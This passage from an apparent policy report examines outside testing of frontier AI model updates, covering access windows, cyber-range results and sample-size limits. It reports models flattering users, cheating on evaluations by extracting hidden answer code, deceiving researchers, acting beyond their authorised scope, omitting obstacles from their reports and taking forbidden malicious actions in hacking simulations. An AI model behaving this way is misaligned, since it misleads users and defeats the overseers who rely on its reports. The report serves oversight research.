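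| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Sept 2025 | UK AISI, Apollo | Behaviour | Less than a week | Yes | Tested |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 2026 | None | – | – | – | No public statement found |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Sept 2026 | METR | Loss of control | Not stated | Unclear, summary the same month | Tested |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 2026 | None | – | – | – | No public statement found |
| GPT-5.1 | Nov 2025 | None | – | – | – | No public statement found |
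| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | Nov 2025 | Apollo | Behaviour | Not stated | Probably | Tested |
| GPT-5.2 | Dec 2025 | None | – | – | – | No public statement found |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | Feb 2026 | Apollo | Behaviour | Not stated | Probably | Tested |
| GPT-5.4 | Mar 2026 | Apollo | Behaviour | Not stated | Probably | Tested |
| GPT-5.5 | Spring 2026 | UK AISI | Safeguards | Not stated | Unclear | Tested |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 (limited launch announced in June) | UK AISI | Safeguards | Not stated | Yes, at least in part | Tested |
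| GPT-6 Astra | Sept 2026 | UK AISI, Apollo, SecureBio, Gray Swan | Behaviour, ability to evade monitoring, biology, safeguards | Three days for Apollo | In part | Tested |
| GPT-6 Sol and Luna, October update | Oct 2026 | None | – | – | – | No public statement found |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | Oct 2026 | None | – | – | – | No public statement found |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Nov 2026 | UK AISI, SecureBio | Cyber, behaviour, biology, safeguards | Four days of UK AISI cyber tests; 19 days for SecureBio | In part | Tested |
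| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Mar 2025 | None | – | – | – | No public statement found |
| Gemini 3 | Nov 2025 | UK AISI | Not stated | Not stated | Unclear | Tested |
| Gemini 4 | 2026 | None | – | – | – | No public statement found |

### Two ways of counting

Coverage is 12 of the 20 releases listed, or 60%. That is a minimum for these releases, but a longer list would probably give a lower figure because small updates are less likely to have a named tester. Adding only GPT-4.1, which OpenAI released in April 2025 without a system card, would lower coverage to 57%.

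The second count covers only releases that the developer called more capable. If any claimed improvement qualifies, this barely shortens the list, because companies describe almost every new version as better at something. A stricter rule counts only releases for which the developer reported a marked gain, overall or in an important area.

Four releases clearly qualify. Anthropic reported that the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet was much better at programming. OpenAI called the GPT-5.6 models "a meaningful step up in cybersecurity capability". OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes GPT-6 Astra as the most capable model the company had broadly deployed. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents GPT-6.2 Astra as the company's new frontier model for the hardest projects.

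Outsiders tested all four releases, so coverage is 100%. This figure is biased upward because a developer that documents an update thoroughly is likely to describe both the gain and the outside tests, which makes well-documented releases more likely to be counted. Anthropic and Google presumably made similar claims for Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4. Including those two would reduce coverage to four out of six, or 67%.

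There is clear evidence for only three of the 12 tested releases (GPT-5.4, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra) that a tester had a near-final version or a launch candidate. Testers may have had such versions of other releases too, but the testers' and developers' descriptions don't establish it.

### What other tallies cover

No published tally seems to track outside testing release by release. The governments' own totals don't show which updates the institutes missed.

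The Future of Life Institute (2025) asked companies about outside testing. OpenAI replied that independent assessors, including METR, Apollo and Pattern Labs (now Irregular), had received both early checkpoints and final launch candidates of o3. The American institute tested o3's cyber and biological abilities, and the British one tested areas including cyber and chemical risks.

This account is quite full and covers the testers, the builds and the main risks. But a company choosing an example for a survey will naturally pick a well-tested flagship, so o3 is little guide to how smaller updates were handled that year.

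### Which updates had named testers

The counts of tested releases are 7 of 11 for OpenAI, 4 of 6 for Anthropic and 1 of 3 for Google. These samples are too small to rank the companies, and they also reflect how much each company publishes. Google's record is particularly hard to judge because only three of its releases are listed.

The pattern is clearer at OpenAI, where the strongest models and the coding models usually have a named tester, while general-purpose and cheaper updates often don't. In November 2025, for example, Apollo examined GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, but no named tester has turned up for GPT-5.1 itself. A month later, *Update to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) described OpenAI's approach to reducing GPT-5.2's risks as largely the same as for GPT-5 and GPT-5.1. That may be a good reason to expect similar results, but it doesn't show whether anyone outside OpenAI tested GPT-5.2.

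In autumn 2026, OpenAI made several changes between two well-tested releases, GPT-6 Astra on 3 September and GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. It added GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on 22 September, then published *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) for an update to both on 7 October. GPT-6.1 Terra followed on 26 October, and OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists another update to Luna on 29 October. The page also lists documents for more specialised products.

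OpenAI did test these models itself. Its *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers GPT-6.1 Terra's resistance to jailbreaks, its deception of users, and whether it would attack a honeypot, a deliberately vulnerable system that the model has been told to leave alone. An update without a named outside tester may therefore have been tested a good deal by its developer, but there is no evidence that anyone else assessed it.

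### Which testers and which risks

UK AISI is the most frequent tester, with eight of the 12 tested releases, followed by Apollo with five and METR, SecureBio and the American government centre with two each. The table lists no 2026 releases for the centre, at least partly because the centre publishes so little about American models. It may have tested several 2026 releases, including some that have no named tester in the table.

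Outside testers most often examined behaviour and safeguards, each in six releases. They ran biology tests on three, or 15% of the full list. The evidence clearly shows a pre-launch test of cyber abilities for only two releases, the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-6.2 Astra, which surely understates the amount of cyber testing. gentic.news' *GPT-5.5 Ties Claude Mythos in Enterprise Cyber Attack Tests, AISI Finds* reports UK AISI scores for GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, but it's unclear whether the institute ran those tests before each launch.

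The best-documented outside test in the list is a biology one. SecureBio received GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October and gave OpenAI preliminary findings four days later. OpenAI sent updated launch candidates on 6 November, and SecureBio delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before release. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), it worked with several variants of one checkpoint, including:

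- a version with the biological filters off
- an unreleased version without biological safeguards of any kind
- versions with the full safeguards planned for customers.

That allowed SecureBio to distinguish changes in the model from changes in the system around it. In one test, SecureBio asks a model to help evade the screening that DNA suppliers use to catch dangerous orders. Earlier pre-release models, including GPT-6 Astra, had refused every such request even with the filters off. The first GPT-6.2 Astra variant refused only 2.1%. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request.

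The full system had blocked these requests throughout, so customers would have had some protection anyway. The fix still matters, because someone might bypass the filters or get permission to use the model without them. The case is also a good example of an update losing a safeguard its predecessor had.

SecureBio published its findings on 2 December, about two weeks after the launch. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) came out on release day and included some outside work. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) lists a section on UK AISI's behaviour tests. Turner's *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) describes a Sequitur Research test of how much simulated laboratory work the model could do by itself.

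Results for GPT-6 Astra also came out in stages. OpenAI reported in its system card that the model took malicious actions over the internet in 60 of 499 runs of UK AISI's simulated hacking challenges when its instructions didn't mention internet access. It did so in 2 of 500 runs when the instructions more explicitly forbade access. More than three weeks after release, *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* (Constantin, 2026) reported a much higher rate. The figures presumably come from different set-ups, but anyone who read only the system card would have missed the higher one.

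### The Zero Energy cyber range

UK AISI's study of GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, published on 1 December 2026, is unusually useful for judging updates because it tested successive versions on the same hard task. That task, a cyber range called Zero Energy, simulates the IT network of a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research. Each model had to find a way to compromise the network and carry out the whole attack without human help.

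Unlike UK AISI's earlier ranges, Zero Energy had no weak route planted by staff for models to find. UK AISI describes it as a network whose designers had considered likely threats and put the design through a security review. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that UK AISI built it over five months with the security firm SpecterOps, and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design.

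Both Astra models solved the range in every run they finished. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that an unrelated infrastructure fault stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. GPT-5.6 Sol, included as a comparison, failed every attempt.

| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed runs solved | None | 11 of 11 | 12 of 12 |
| Median time to solve | – | 42.6 hours | 15.4 hours |
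| Median cost to solve | – | $429 | $168 |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Some news coverage compared that time with the five months spent building the network, which is a different job from breaking into it. Nobody reported how long human attackers would have needed.

How the models got in arguably matters more than how fast they did it. Both formed and tested hypotheses about the network, then built or repaired tools to exploit what they found. UK AISI had not seen this kind of original research in its ranges before. It concluded that the results supported OpenAI's rating of both models as "Critical" for cyber, the top level in the company's framework. One criterion for that level is that a model can devise and carry out a new attack on a well-defended target from start to finish, given only a high-level goal.

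UK AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, finishing four days before launch. OpenAI had sent SecureBio its launch candidates on 6 November, and UK AISI may have had a similar build. It is unclear whether GPT-6 Astra's runs took place before that model's release in September. The public didn't see the results for either model until December.

The institute switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results don't show what an ordinary customer could do. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that OpenAI told The Guardian it launched GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter safeguards on higher-risk cyber help and extra vetting for people who wanted broader access. Zero Energy didn't test whether those measures worked.

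The range was also easier than a real company's network in some respects. It had automated defences but no security team watching for intruders, so the study doesn't show whether the models would have escaped notice. It was smaller than most corporate networks and had no cloud systems or real users, so the models had less to navigate but also fewer ways in. The models had no internet access.

A configuration mistake also helped them. It gave them more initial access to internal systems than UK AISI had intended, although they still had no login credentials. In effect, they began like an attacker who already had a foothold. In the next version, UK AISI plans to test starting points outside and inside the network separately, which should show how much of the result came from breaking in and how much from moving around afterwards.

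Even so, the result is impressive. UK AISI had expected the range to stay difficult for much longer, and it regards the scores as a minimum for what the models can do.

### What two versions on one task reveal

GPT-6 Astra, released in September, could already succeed on Zero Energy. If UK AISI had tested GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6.2 Astra but skipped this model, the jump from no successes to 12 out of 12 would have appeared to come from the November update.

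Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* supports this reading with different tasks. On its FrontierCyber tests, which use real software and hardware, success rose from 14% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 63% for GPT-6 Astra on easy challenges, and from 17% to 39% on hard ones. Neither model solved any challenges in the top category. On simulated start-to-finish attacks, the average success rate rose from 27% to 59%.

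OpenAI's own tests had also found that GPT-5.6 Sol could not carry out autonomous attacks on hardened targets. The model's failures on Zero Energy are consistent with that, though UK AISI cautioned that the model might have succeeded with more time, more computation or different prompts.

Both Astra models succeeded in every run, so their success rates show almost nothing about the difference between them. If the runs were independent, 12 successes out of 12 would be compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 22% at the 95% confidence level, and 11 out of 11 with a rate of up to about 24%. With so few runs, one model could be noticeably more reliable than the other without the test detecting it.

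The newer model's median solution took 64% less time and cost 61% less than its predecessor's. This makes it more useful to an attacker who wants to try many targets, even if it can't break into anything the older model couldn't.

The time difference also shows how much a tester's limits can affect the apparent size of an update. If UK AISI had stopped every run after 24 hours, at least half of GPT-6 Astra's successes would have become failures, while at least half of GPT-6.2 Astra's would still have counted, and the gap in success rates would have been large. Both results would be valid, but readers would need to know the time limit to interpret them.

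On an easier or harder task, success rates may differ, but the sample can be too small to show why. Earlier in 2026, UK AISI tested two checkpoints of Claude Mythos Preview, which was unusual because both had the same model name. The newer checkpoint solved a simulated corporate attack called The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3 of 10, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. Two equally good checkpoints would show a gap at least that large more than a third of the time.

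The newer checkpoint also solved Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system, in 3 of 10 attempts. No earlier model had solved it, so it is more likely that the model had really improved. No one could have known from the name "Mythos Preview" alone that the model had changed.

Reports of the same tests differ on whether GPT-5.5 succeeded two or three times in ten attempts at The Last Ones. With so few attempts, one misreported run changes the success rate by ten percentage points. The larger set of expert hacking challenges is probably a better guide to that update. GPT-5.5 scored 71.4% on those challenges, compared with 52.4% for GPT-5.4.

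Zero Energy also measures only one kind of ability, and GPT-6.2 Astra improved on some tests while declining on others. SecureBio found no clear jump in biology. The new model scored about three percentage points higher than GPT-6 Astra on a test of practical virology, but lower on two other biology tests. In the version without safeguards, the score for evading DNA screening fell from 72.8% to 69.8%.

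Other changes were less reassuring. Mowshowitz reports that GPT-6.2 Astra was the first released OpenAI model to reach the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. OpenAI also found that the model had become less resistant to jailbreaks, and adjusted its refusals in response. The model was also more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave known obstacles out of reports on its work. A tester who repeated only the biology tests would reasonably have called this a minor update.

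## Why some updates are released without outside testing

Eight of the 20 releases in the list above have no named outside tester. Developers rarely explain such gaps, so outsiders have to infer the reasons from what companies say about their own tests and reports. Those statements suggest five ways in which an update can miss outside testing:

- The developer decides that it isn't a frontier model.
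- The developer decides that the change is too small to need new tests.
- The developer changes a model but keeps its name, so outsiders see no obvious launch.
- Only the tools, safeguards or computing power around the model change.
- The launch date leaves no time.

Several of these can apply to the same update.

### GPT-4.1 and the frontier label

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 to software developers on 14 April 2025 without a system card. A spokesperson said the model was "not a frontier model" and so would not get a separate system card, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report* (2025). When the model reached ChatGPT a month later, OpenAI added that it introduced no new modalities (kinds of input or output, such as images or speech) or ways of interacting with the model, as *OpenAI brings its GPT-4.1 models to ChatGPT* reported.

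GPT-4.1 was a large step up from GPT-4o, though OpenAI had stronger models. eWeek's *OpenAI Launches GPT-4.1 in ChatGPT, Responding to Strong User Demand* reports that it scored 21.4 points higher than GPT-4o on SWE-bench Verified, a test of real programming problems. OpenAI reported that human graders preferred websites made by GPT-4.1 to those made by GPT-4o 80% of the time. Two governments examined the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release, although it had gained less than 16 points on the same test.

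Thomas Woodside, co-founder of the Secure AI Project, told TechCrunch that the model's better performance made a safety report more important, because a more sophisticated model could pose more risk. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, said system cards were voluntary but were also the industry's main way of describing its safety tests. Before the 2023 AI safety summit in Britain, OpenAI had called them "a key part" of its approach to accountability.

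Outsiders may still have tested GPT-4.1. OpenAI could also have argued that outsiders had tested o3, a stronger model it released the same week. If o3 could not help much with a cyberattack, GPT-4.1 probably couldn't either.

That argument works for abilities but not for safeguards, because a weaker model can be easier to jailbreak. In May, VentureBeat reported that GPT-4.1 had scored 0.23 on StrongReject, an academic test of resistance to jailbreaks, behind both o3 and the small GPT-4o-mini. It did much better, at 0.96, on jailbreak prompts collected from people. Customers would have wanted to see a result like the low score at launch, even though it doesn't show that GPT-4.1 was dangerous.

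### Small changes and changes around the model

When OpenAI updated GPT-5.6 Sol in August 2026, it did not run its tests of AI self-improvement on the new version. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) explains that the new version performed similarly to the July version on several tests of intelligence, and that the July version had fallen below the danger threshold. The skipped tests were the company's own, but a developer that sees no need to repeat a test is unlikely to ask an outsider to repeat it.

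Skipping a test can be reasonable. In the same update, OpenAI skipped one of three tests for the highest level of biological risk because the other two results were already below their thresholds. The rating depended on a majority of the three tests, so the last result could not have changed it. The self-improvement decision was less well supported because it relied on general tests to reveal any change in a more specific ability.

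The clearest examples of updates that leave the underlying model unchanged involve computing power. OpenAI's o3-pro, released in June 2025, used the same model as o3 but spent more computation on each answer. OpenAI did not publish a system card for o3-pro and referred readers to o3's. Similarly, the GPT-5.4 system card, from March 2026, covered the standard reasoning model but not GPT-5.4 Pro.

Developers release some updates without outside testing on the reasoning that tests of the underlying model should already account for what someone could build around it. Whether they do depends on how hard the testers tried to draw out the model's abilities. With GPT-5, OpenAI treated most results for the ordinary reasoning model as good proxies for the pro version, but it ran the biology tests on the pro version as well, because extra computation could raise those scores and the model was already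 close to a danger threshold. A developer could apply the same rule to a new tool or a loosened filter and retest wherever the last version came close to a threshold.

### Too little time before launch

No developer seems to have publicly said that it skipped an outside test because it ran out of time. Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro, the nearest case, in March 2025 before publishing a safety report. On 2 April, a spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that Google had tested the model internally before release and that a report was "forthcoming", but did not mention outside testers. Google had still not published the report a week later. Reports can be late for many reasons, but a company that launches a model before its safety report is ready has probably not set aside weeks for outside testing either.

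Competitive pressure led OpenAI to give safety testers less time and fewer resources, according to a Financial Times report cited by TechCrunch. OpenAI also launched its deep research tool weeks before publishing the tool's system card. Lack of time can also affect only part of a release. For example, UK AISI tested GPT-5.5 but reportedly could not verify its final safeguards.

### The flattering update to GPT-4o

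The best-documented failure of an update released under an existing model name is the GPT-4o update of April 2025, which OpenAI described in detail a week later in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Sycophancy is a model's tendency to please the user at the expense of honesty or good advice. The updated GPT-4o flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

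OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT since May 2024, mostly to change its personality and make it more helpful. For each one, staff tested many small adjustments separately and then combined them. The April update was meant to make better use of user feedback, the model's memory of earlier chats and more recent data.

The sycophancy probably came from the combination of changes. In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers to a prompt, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI added a signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people sometimes reward an answer for agreeing with them. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. ChatGPT's memory seemed to make the problem worse in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence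 of a broad effect.

OpenAI checked the update in four ways. Automated tests covered subjects such as mathematics, programming and personality. Safety tests mainly covered malicious use and answers to high-stakes questions, including ones about suicide. Experienced staff did what OpenAI calls "vibe checks", talking to the model to see how it behaved. Finally, OpenAI gave the model to a small number of users and compared their reactions with reactions to the existing version.

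OpenAI's update to GPT-4o did generally well in automated tests, and users liked it, but some of the company's expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had been discussing sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, yet it had no test for it in the launch process and had not told the expert testers to look for it. It gave more weight to the encouraging user data than to its testers' vague warning and released the update, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

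OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday something was clearly wrong, and late that night staff changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

Adler told Fortune (2025) that the behaviour clearly contradicted the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave, which has a section against sycophancy. A hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted the model's hidden instructions before and after the withdrawal, and identified differences that might have caused the flattery. OpenAI attributed the flattery mostly to training. It had also edited the instructions as an emergency fix, so comparing them was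 not a reliable way to find the original cause.

OpenAI promised several changes to its process:

- It would treat problems such as deception, unreliability and bad personality traits as reasons to block a launch, even if the evidence was indirect and user tests looked good.
- It would add sycophancy tests to its launch process and give more weight to staff who tried the model by hand.
- Some updates would go first to volunteers who wanted to give feedback.
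- It would announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

The last promise addressed OpenAI's misjudgement of the April update's size. OpenAI had not actively publicised the update because it expected the change to be fairly subtle, and the release notes gave too little detail. It concluded that there was "no such thing as a 'small' launch".

### Whether outside tests would have caught the flattery

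The usual outside tests would probably have missed this model's excessive agreeableness, because they measure skills such as hacking and virology. A model that agrees too readily with a lonely or angry user may be no better at either than the previous version. Tests for scheming might not have caught the problem either, because the model's flattery was open.

OpenAI's rules also suggest that outsiders were unlikely to test the update. The company checked for severe risks, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, only in "potentially frontier models". It used external red-teaming for frontier models and for products that introduced risky new features. The update changed the personality of a year-old model, so it did not fit any of these categories.

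Other companies have this gap too. Stelling and colleagues scored 12 safety policies and gave most of them close to zero for commitments to look for previously unknown risks, because the policies concentrated on categories chosen in advance. Brundage and colleagues propose a broader audit that would include addiction to AI and AI's role in self-harm. An auditor looking for those risks would have had a reason to hold long, emotional conversations with the new GPT-4o.

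An outsider who spent a day talking to the model might well have noticed the problem, since OpenAI's staff did, but would have had a similarly vague impression to report. OpenAI might have taken it more seriously from someone with no stake in whether users liked the product, but could still have overruled it.

### The August 2026 update to GPT-5.6

OpenAI still changes models without renaming them, though it now publishes more about the changes. On 6 August 2026 it put new versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna into ChatGPT but kept the July versions in ChatGPT Work and Codex, its coding agent. For a while, "GPT-5.6 Sol" meant two different models, depending on the product. OpenAI distinguishes them by month in its system card.

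The card covers jailbreaks, health advice, factual errors, biology and cyber, but it reports no findings from an outside tester. SecureBio supplied 350 virology questions, but OpenAI itself ran the test. The cyber results came from near-final versions of the models, and OpenAI said it had added no new training designed to improve cyber abilities after that point.

The evidence supports OpenAI's view that little had changed on severe risks. The August version of Sol gave safe answers to 95.4% of prompts in the most serious category of biological misuse, compared with 94.3% for the July version. The change was much bigger for ordinary users. The August version made roughly 60% fewer factual errors on difficult prompts than GPT-5.5 Instant, the model it replaced in ChatGPT. The score on HealthBench Professional, a test of medical answers for clinicians, rose from 38.4 to 54.0.

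Sol also did worse than GPT-5.5 Instant on self-harm in long simulated conversations with difficult users, and the difference was statistically significant. OpenAI saw no increase in undesirable answers when it tried the model with real users, so it went ahead with the release and promised to monitor the model and investigate the discrepancy.

That decision is slightly at odds with OpenAI's promise after the GPT-4o episode to block launches based on indirect evidence, even when user tests look good. The circumstances were better this time, because the company had a specific test and apparently looked for harmful answers as well as popular ones. The simulated conversations were also deliberately extreme. Still, two of OpenAI's own measurements gave conflicting results on self-harm, and an outside opinion would have been useful.

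### The case for leaving small updates alone

A developer might also not want to delay improvements. If OpenAI had held the August update for the 20 business days that the EU code suggests for most evaluations, ChatGPT's users would have spent about another month with a model that made many more mistakes. Updates can also fix safety problems. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.1 scored worse than its predecessor on the company's tests for self-harm, mental health and emotional reliance, and GPT-5.2 improved on all three a month later. An outside test of GPT-5.2 might have delayed those improvements.

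When OpenAI withdrew the overly flattering version of GPT-4o, it was changing a released model, and waiting for outside testing would have kept that version in use longer. Rules on outside testing should therefore let developers restore an earlier version or patch a flaw immediately.

Outside testers are also scarce. Brundage and colleagues name the shortage of qualified auditors as one of the most urgent obstacles to their proposal. A team that spends two weeks testing an update that makes a chatbot slightly more polite has less time to test a model that can break into networks. An update without outside testing still gets internal tests, which can be extensive, as the August card shows.

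These are good arguments against a full outside assessment of every update. They are weaker arguments for letting the developer alone decide which updates are small, because an update's label and the developer's expectations can both be wrong. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol was a point release, but OpenAI called it "a step function better" than GPT-5.5, as quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-5.6*.

GPT-6.1 Astra is a more worrying example. OpenAI planned to release it in October 2026, about a month after GPT-6 Astra, and expected it to be much better at working without human help, according to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026). In internal tests, the model disregarded instructions, tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said it did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, which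 tested whether it stayed within its authorised scope and whether it reported what it had done (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*). OpenAI cancelled the release because the model did not meet the company's safety standards, according to a New York Times report relayed in *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* (Moon, 2026).

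This case supports both sides of the debate over outside testing. A model only one point release newer than GPT-6 Astra behaved markedly worse, so it wasn't safe to assume that Astra's results still applied. But internal testing worked as intended, since OpenAI found the problem itself and gave up a flagship release because of it.

Internal tests had not led OpenAI to fix the missing refusals in GPT-6.2 Astra before SecureBio reported them. In some cases, the early version replaced a dangerous DNA sequence with a harmless one but kept helping the user evade screening. SecureBio thought the substitution reduced the direct risk, but that a user could still apply the advice to a harmful sequence. OpenAI may have already known about the problem, but its tests of general ability would have been a poor way to detect it, because the model's biological abilities had barely changed.

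These examples are not a fair sample, because updates that go wrong attract more attention than uneventful ones. People outside the companies therefore can't tell whether one small update in five changes something important or one in 100. The harm from a mistake also varies with the kind of change. Millions of people could see that GPT-4o had started flattering users, and OpenAI reversed the update within days. If a routine update had made the model better at writing malicious software, ordinary users would have had no reason to complain, and those who noticed might have chosen not to report it.

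## What testers can find in a short access window

With a few days of access, an outside tester can usually run its existing tests and notice large changes. It will struggle to measure a modest improvement, write tests for a new feature, or learn how much the model would help a real person do something dangerous. SecureBio caught the missing refusals in GPT-6.2 Astra within days, but it had a 19-day window, which also left about a week to check OpenAI's fix. Most other recorded windows are shorter.

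### Reported access windows

| Tester | Model | Reported window |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo | GPT-6 Astra | Three days |
| UK AISI (cyber tests) | GPT-6.2 Astra | Four days |
| UK AISI and Apollo | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Less than a week |
| Outside testers | Claude Sonnet 4 | One week |
| METR | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | Two weeks |
| SecureBio | GPT-6.2 Astra | 19 days |
| US AISI and UK AISI | o1 | "Limited period" |
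| METR | GPT-5.6 Sol | Not stated |

These figures are not strictly comparable, because some include time spent writing the report and others may not. Charnock and colleagues describe the Sonnet 4.5 window as one week elsewhere in their paper. As of January 2026, they knew of no developer that had given outsiders more than the 20 business days in the EU code.

A window can also contain much less testing time than its length suggests. METR published a dated account of its work on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025:

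- 4 November: METR received an early checkpoint.
- 5 November: It gained access to the model's written reasoning and sent OpenAI questions about training and safeguards.
- 7 November: OpenAI supplied a newer checkpoint.
- 10 November: OpenAI answered the most important questions.
- 11 November: OpenAI told METR to treat the 7 November checkpoint as final.
- 12 November: OpenAI warned that a bug might have affected that checkpoint and that METR should ideally run its tests again.
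- 14 November: METR sent OpenAI a draft report.

METR collected almost all its published results after the bug warning. It therefore had about two days to repeat the tests before sending the draft, though it may have continued testing until it published the report on 19 November.

### The steps of an evaluation

A tester first has to connect its software to the model and check that both work. The faults in the tested build of o1 show how this can use up time. With GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR found that OpenAI's interface could not return several candidate responses to one request. This made METR's agent use more tokens (the small pieces of text that models process), so METR raised the limit to 32 million per attempt, the highest it had ever used. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR a set-up guide for its Codex tools, which presumably helped.

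Rate limits, which cap how many requests a tester can send in a given time, can waste much of a short window. Charnock and colleagues warn that the limits set for ordinary customers may keep testers from getting statistically significant results. OpenAI reports that Apollo had high-throughput access to a GPT-6 Astra checkpoint with visible reasoning for two of its three days.

The developer's data policy can also limit testing. OpenAI did not offer zero data retention on the connection that showed METR the model's reasoning, so OpenAI could keep a record of METR's tasks. Testers try to keep their best tasks private, because a future model might learn the answers in training. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that after the release of Claude Fable 5, some evaluators withheld private prompts because Anthropic would keep them for 30 days. Anthropic's filters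 also sent some test questions to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8, and testers couldn't readily tell which model had answered.

Testers next adapt the tasks. METR's main measure is a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. METR estimated 2 hours 42 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. When staff read failed runs, they found seven tasks that were ambiguous or required tools the agent didn't have. Removing those tasks raised the estimate to 3 hours 28 minutes. It also raised GPT-5's estimate by about the same proportion, so the faulty tasks barely affected the comparison between the two models.

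Elicitation means adjusting the prompts, tools and budget until the model does as well as it can. METR tried OpenAI's Codex tools and a simple form of compaction, and both seemed to work worse than its own agent software. But METR acknowledged that the comparison was imperfect. It could not run them on exactly the same tasks, and it had spent much less time refining the compaction version.

Then staff have to read what the model did. METR used an automated monitor to screen 385 runs for cheating, such as exploiting a bug in the scoring. The monitor flagged 27 runs, and staff confirmed cheating in 14 of them. Counting those 14 as failures cut the estimated time horizon by about an hour.

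That step made a much bigger difference with GPT-5.6 Sol, whose detected cheating rate was higher than that of any public model METR had tested with the same agent software. On one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR (2026) gives three estimates of the model's time horizon:

- about 11 hours if cheating counts as failure
- 71 hours if METR discards the runs with cheating
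- more than 270 hours if cheating counts as success.

METR concluded, "we do not consider any of these numbers to represent a robust measurement". Discarding the attempts that involved cheating left no data for several of the most informative long tasks, and more time to read transcripts would not have solved this. METR would have needed new tasks that were harder to cheat on.

Studies with human participants take longest. Some of this work can happen before the window opens. For example, METR has already collected human completion times for its tasks, mostly from paid contractors. But a study of how much a new model helps people has to use that model. Researchers must recruit participants, assign some of them to work without the model, and wait for everyone to finish. If the task involves growing cells in a laboratory, that step alone could take weeks.

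Reporting, the last step, also takes time from the window if the tester wants to publish at launch. METR's *Evaluation reports* dates its reports on GPT-4.5, o3, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to the day each model was released. OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the GPT-5.1-Codex-Max report, which appeared five days after METR sent the draft. METR says the review was meant to protect confidential information and didn't change any conclusions. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* covers the alignment tests by UK AISI and Apollo in about two pages.

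Here is a rough estimate of what an experienced team with a ready-made set of tests could do:

| Step | Three days | One week | Four weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connecting and debugging | Yes, if nothing serious breaks | Yes | Yes, including a replacement build |
| Adapting tasks | Small fixes | A few changed tasks | Some new tasks |
| Elicitation | Existing prompts and tools | A few variations | Several rounds of improvement |
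| Repeated runs | Thousands of short runs, a few long ones | More of both | Enough long runs to show large differences |
| Reading transcripts | Automated screening and a small sample | All flagged runs | Flagged runs and a large sample |
| Human participants | No | No | A small study, if recruitment is already complete |
| Reporting | A few paragraphs | A short summary | A full report, with time for the developer's review |

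Charnock and colleagues argue that testers with three weeks or less can often find only obvious weaknesses, and usually lack the time to adapt their methods or repeat failed tests. METR's experience suggests this claim is slightly too strong, because METR repeated most of its tests within days, though only because the tasks and software already existed.

### How many attempts it takes to tell two versions apart

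Suppose an old version of a model succeeds at 50% of tasks and the update succeeds at 55%. The tester wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference (80% power) and will accept a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no difference (5% significance). If every attempt is independent, the number of attempts needed for each version is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

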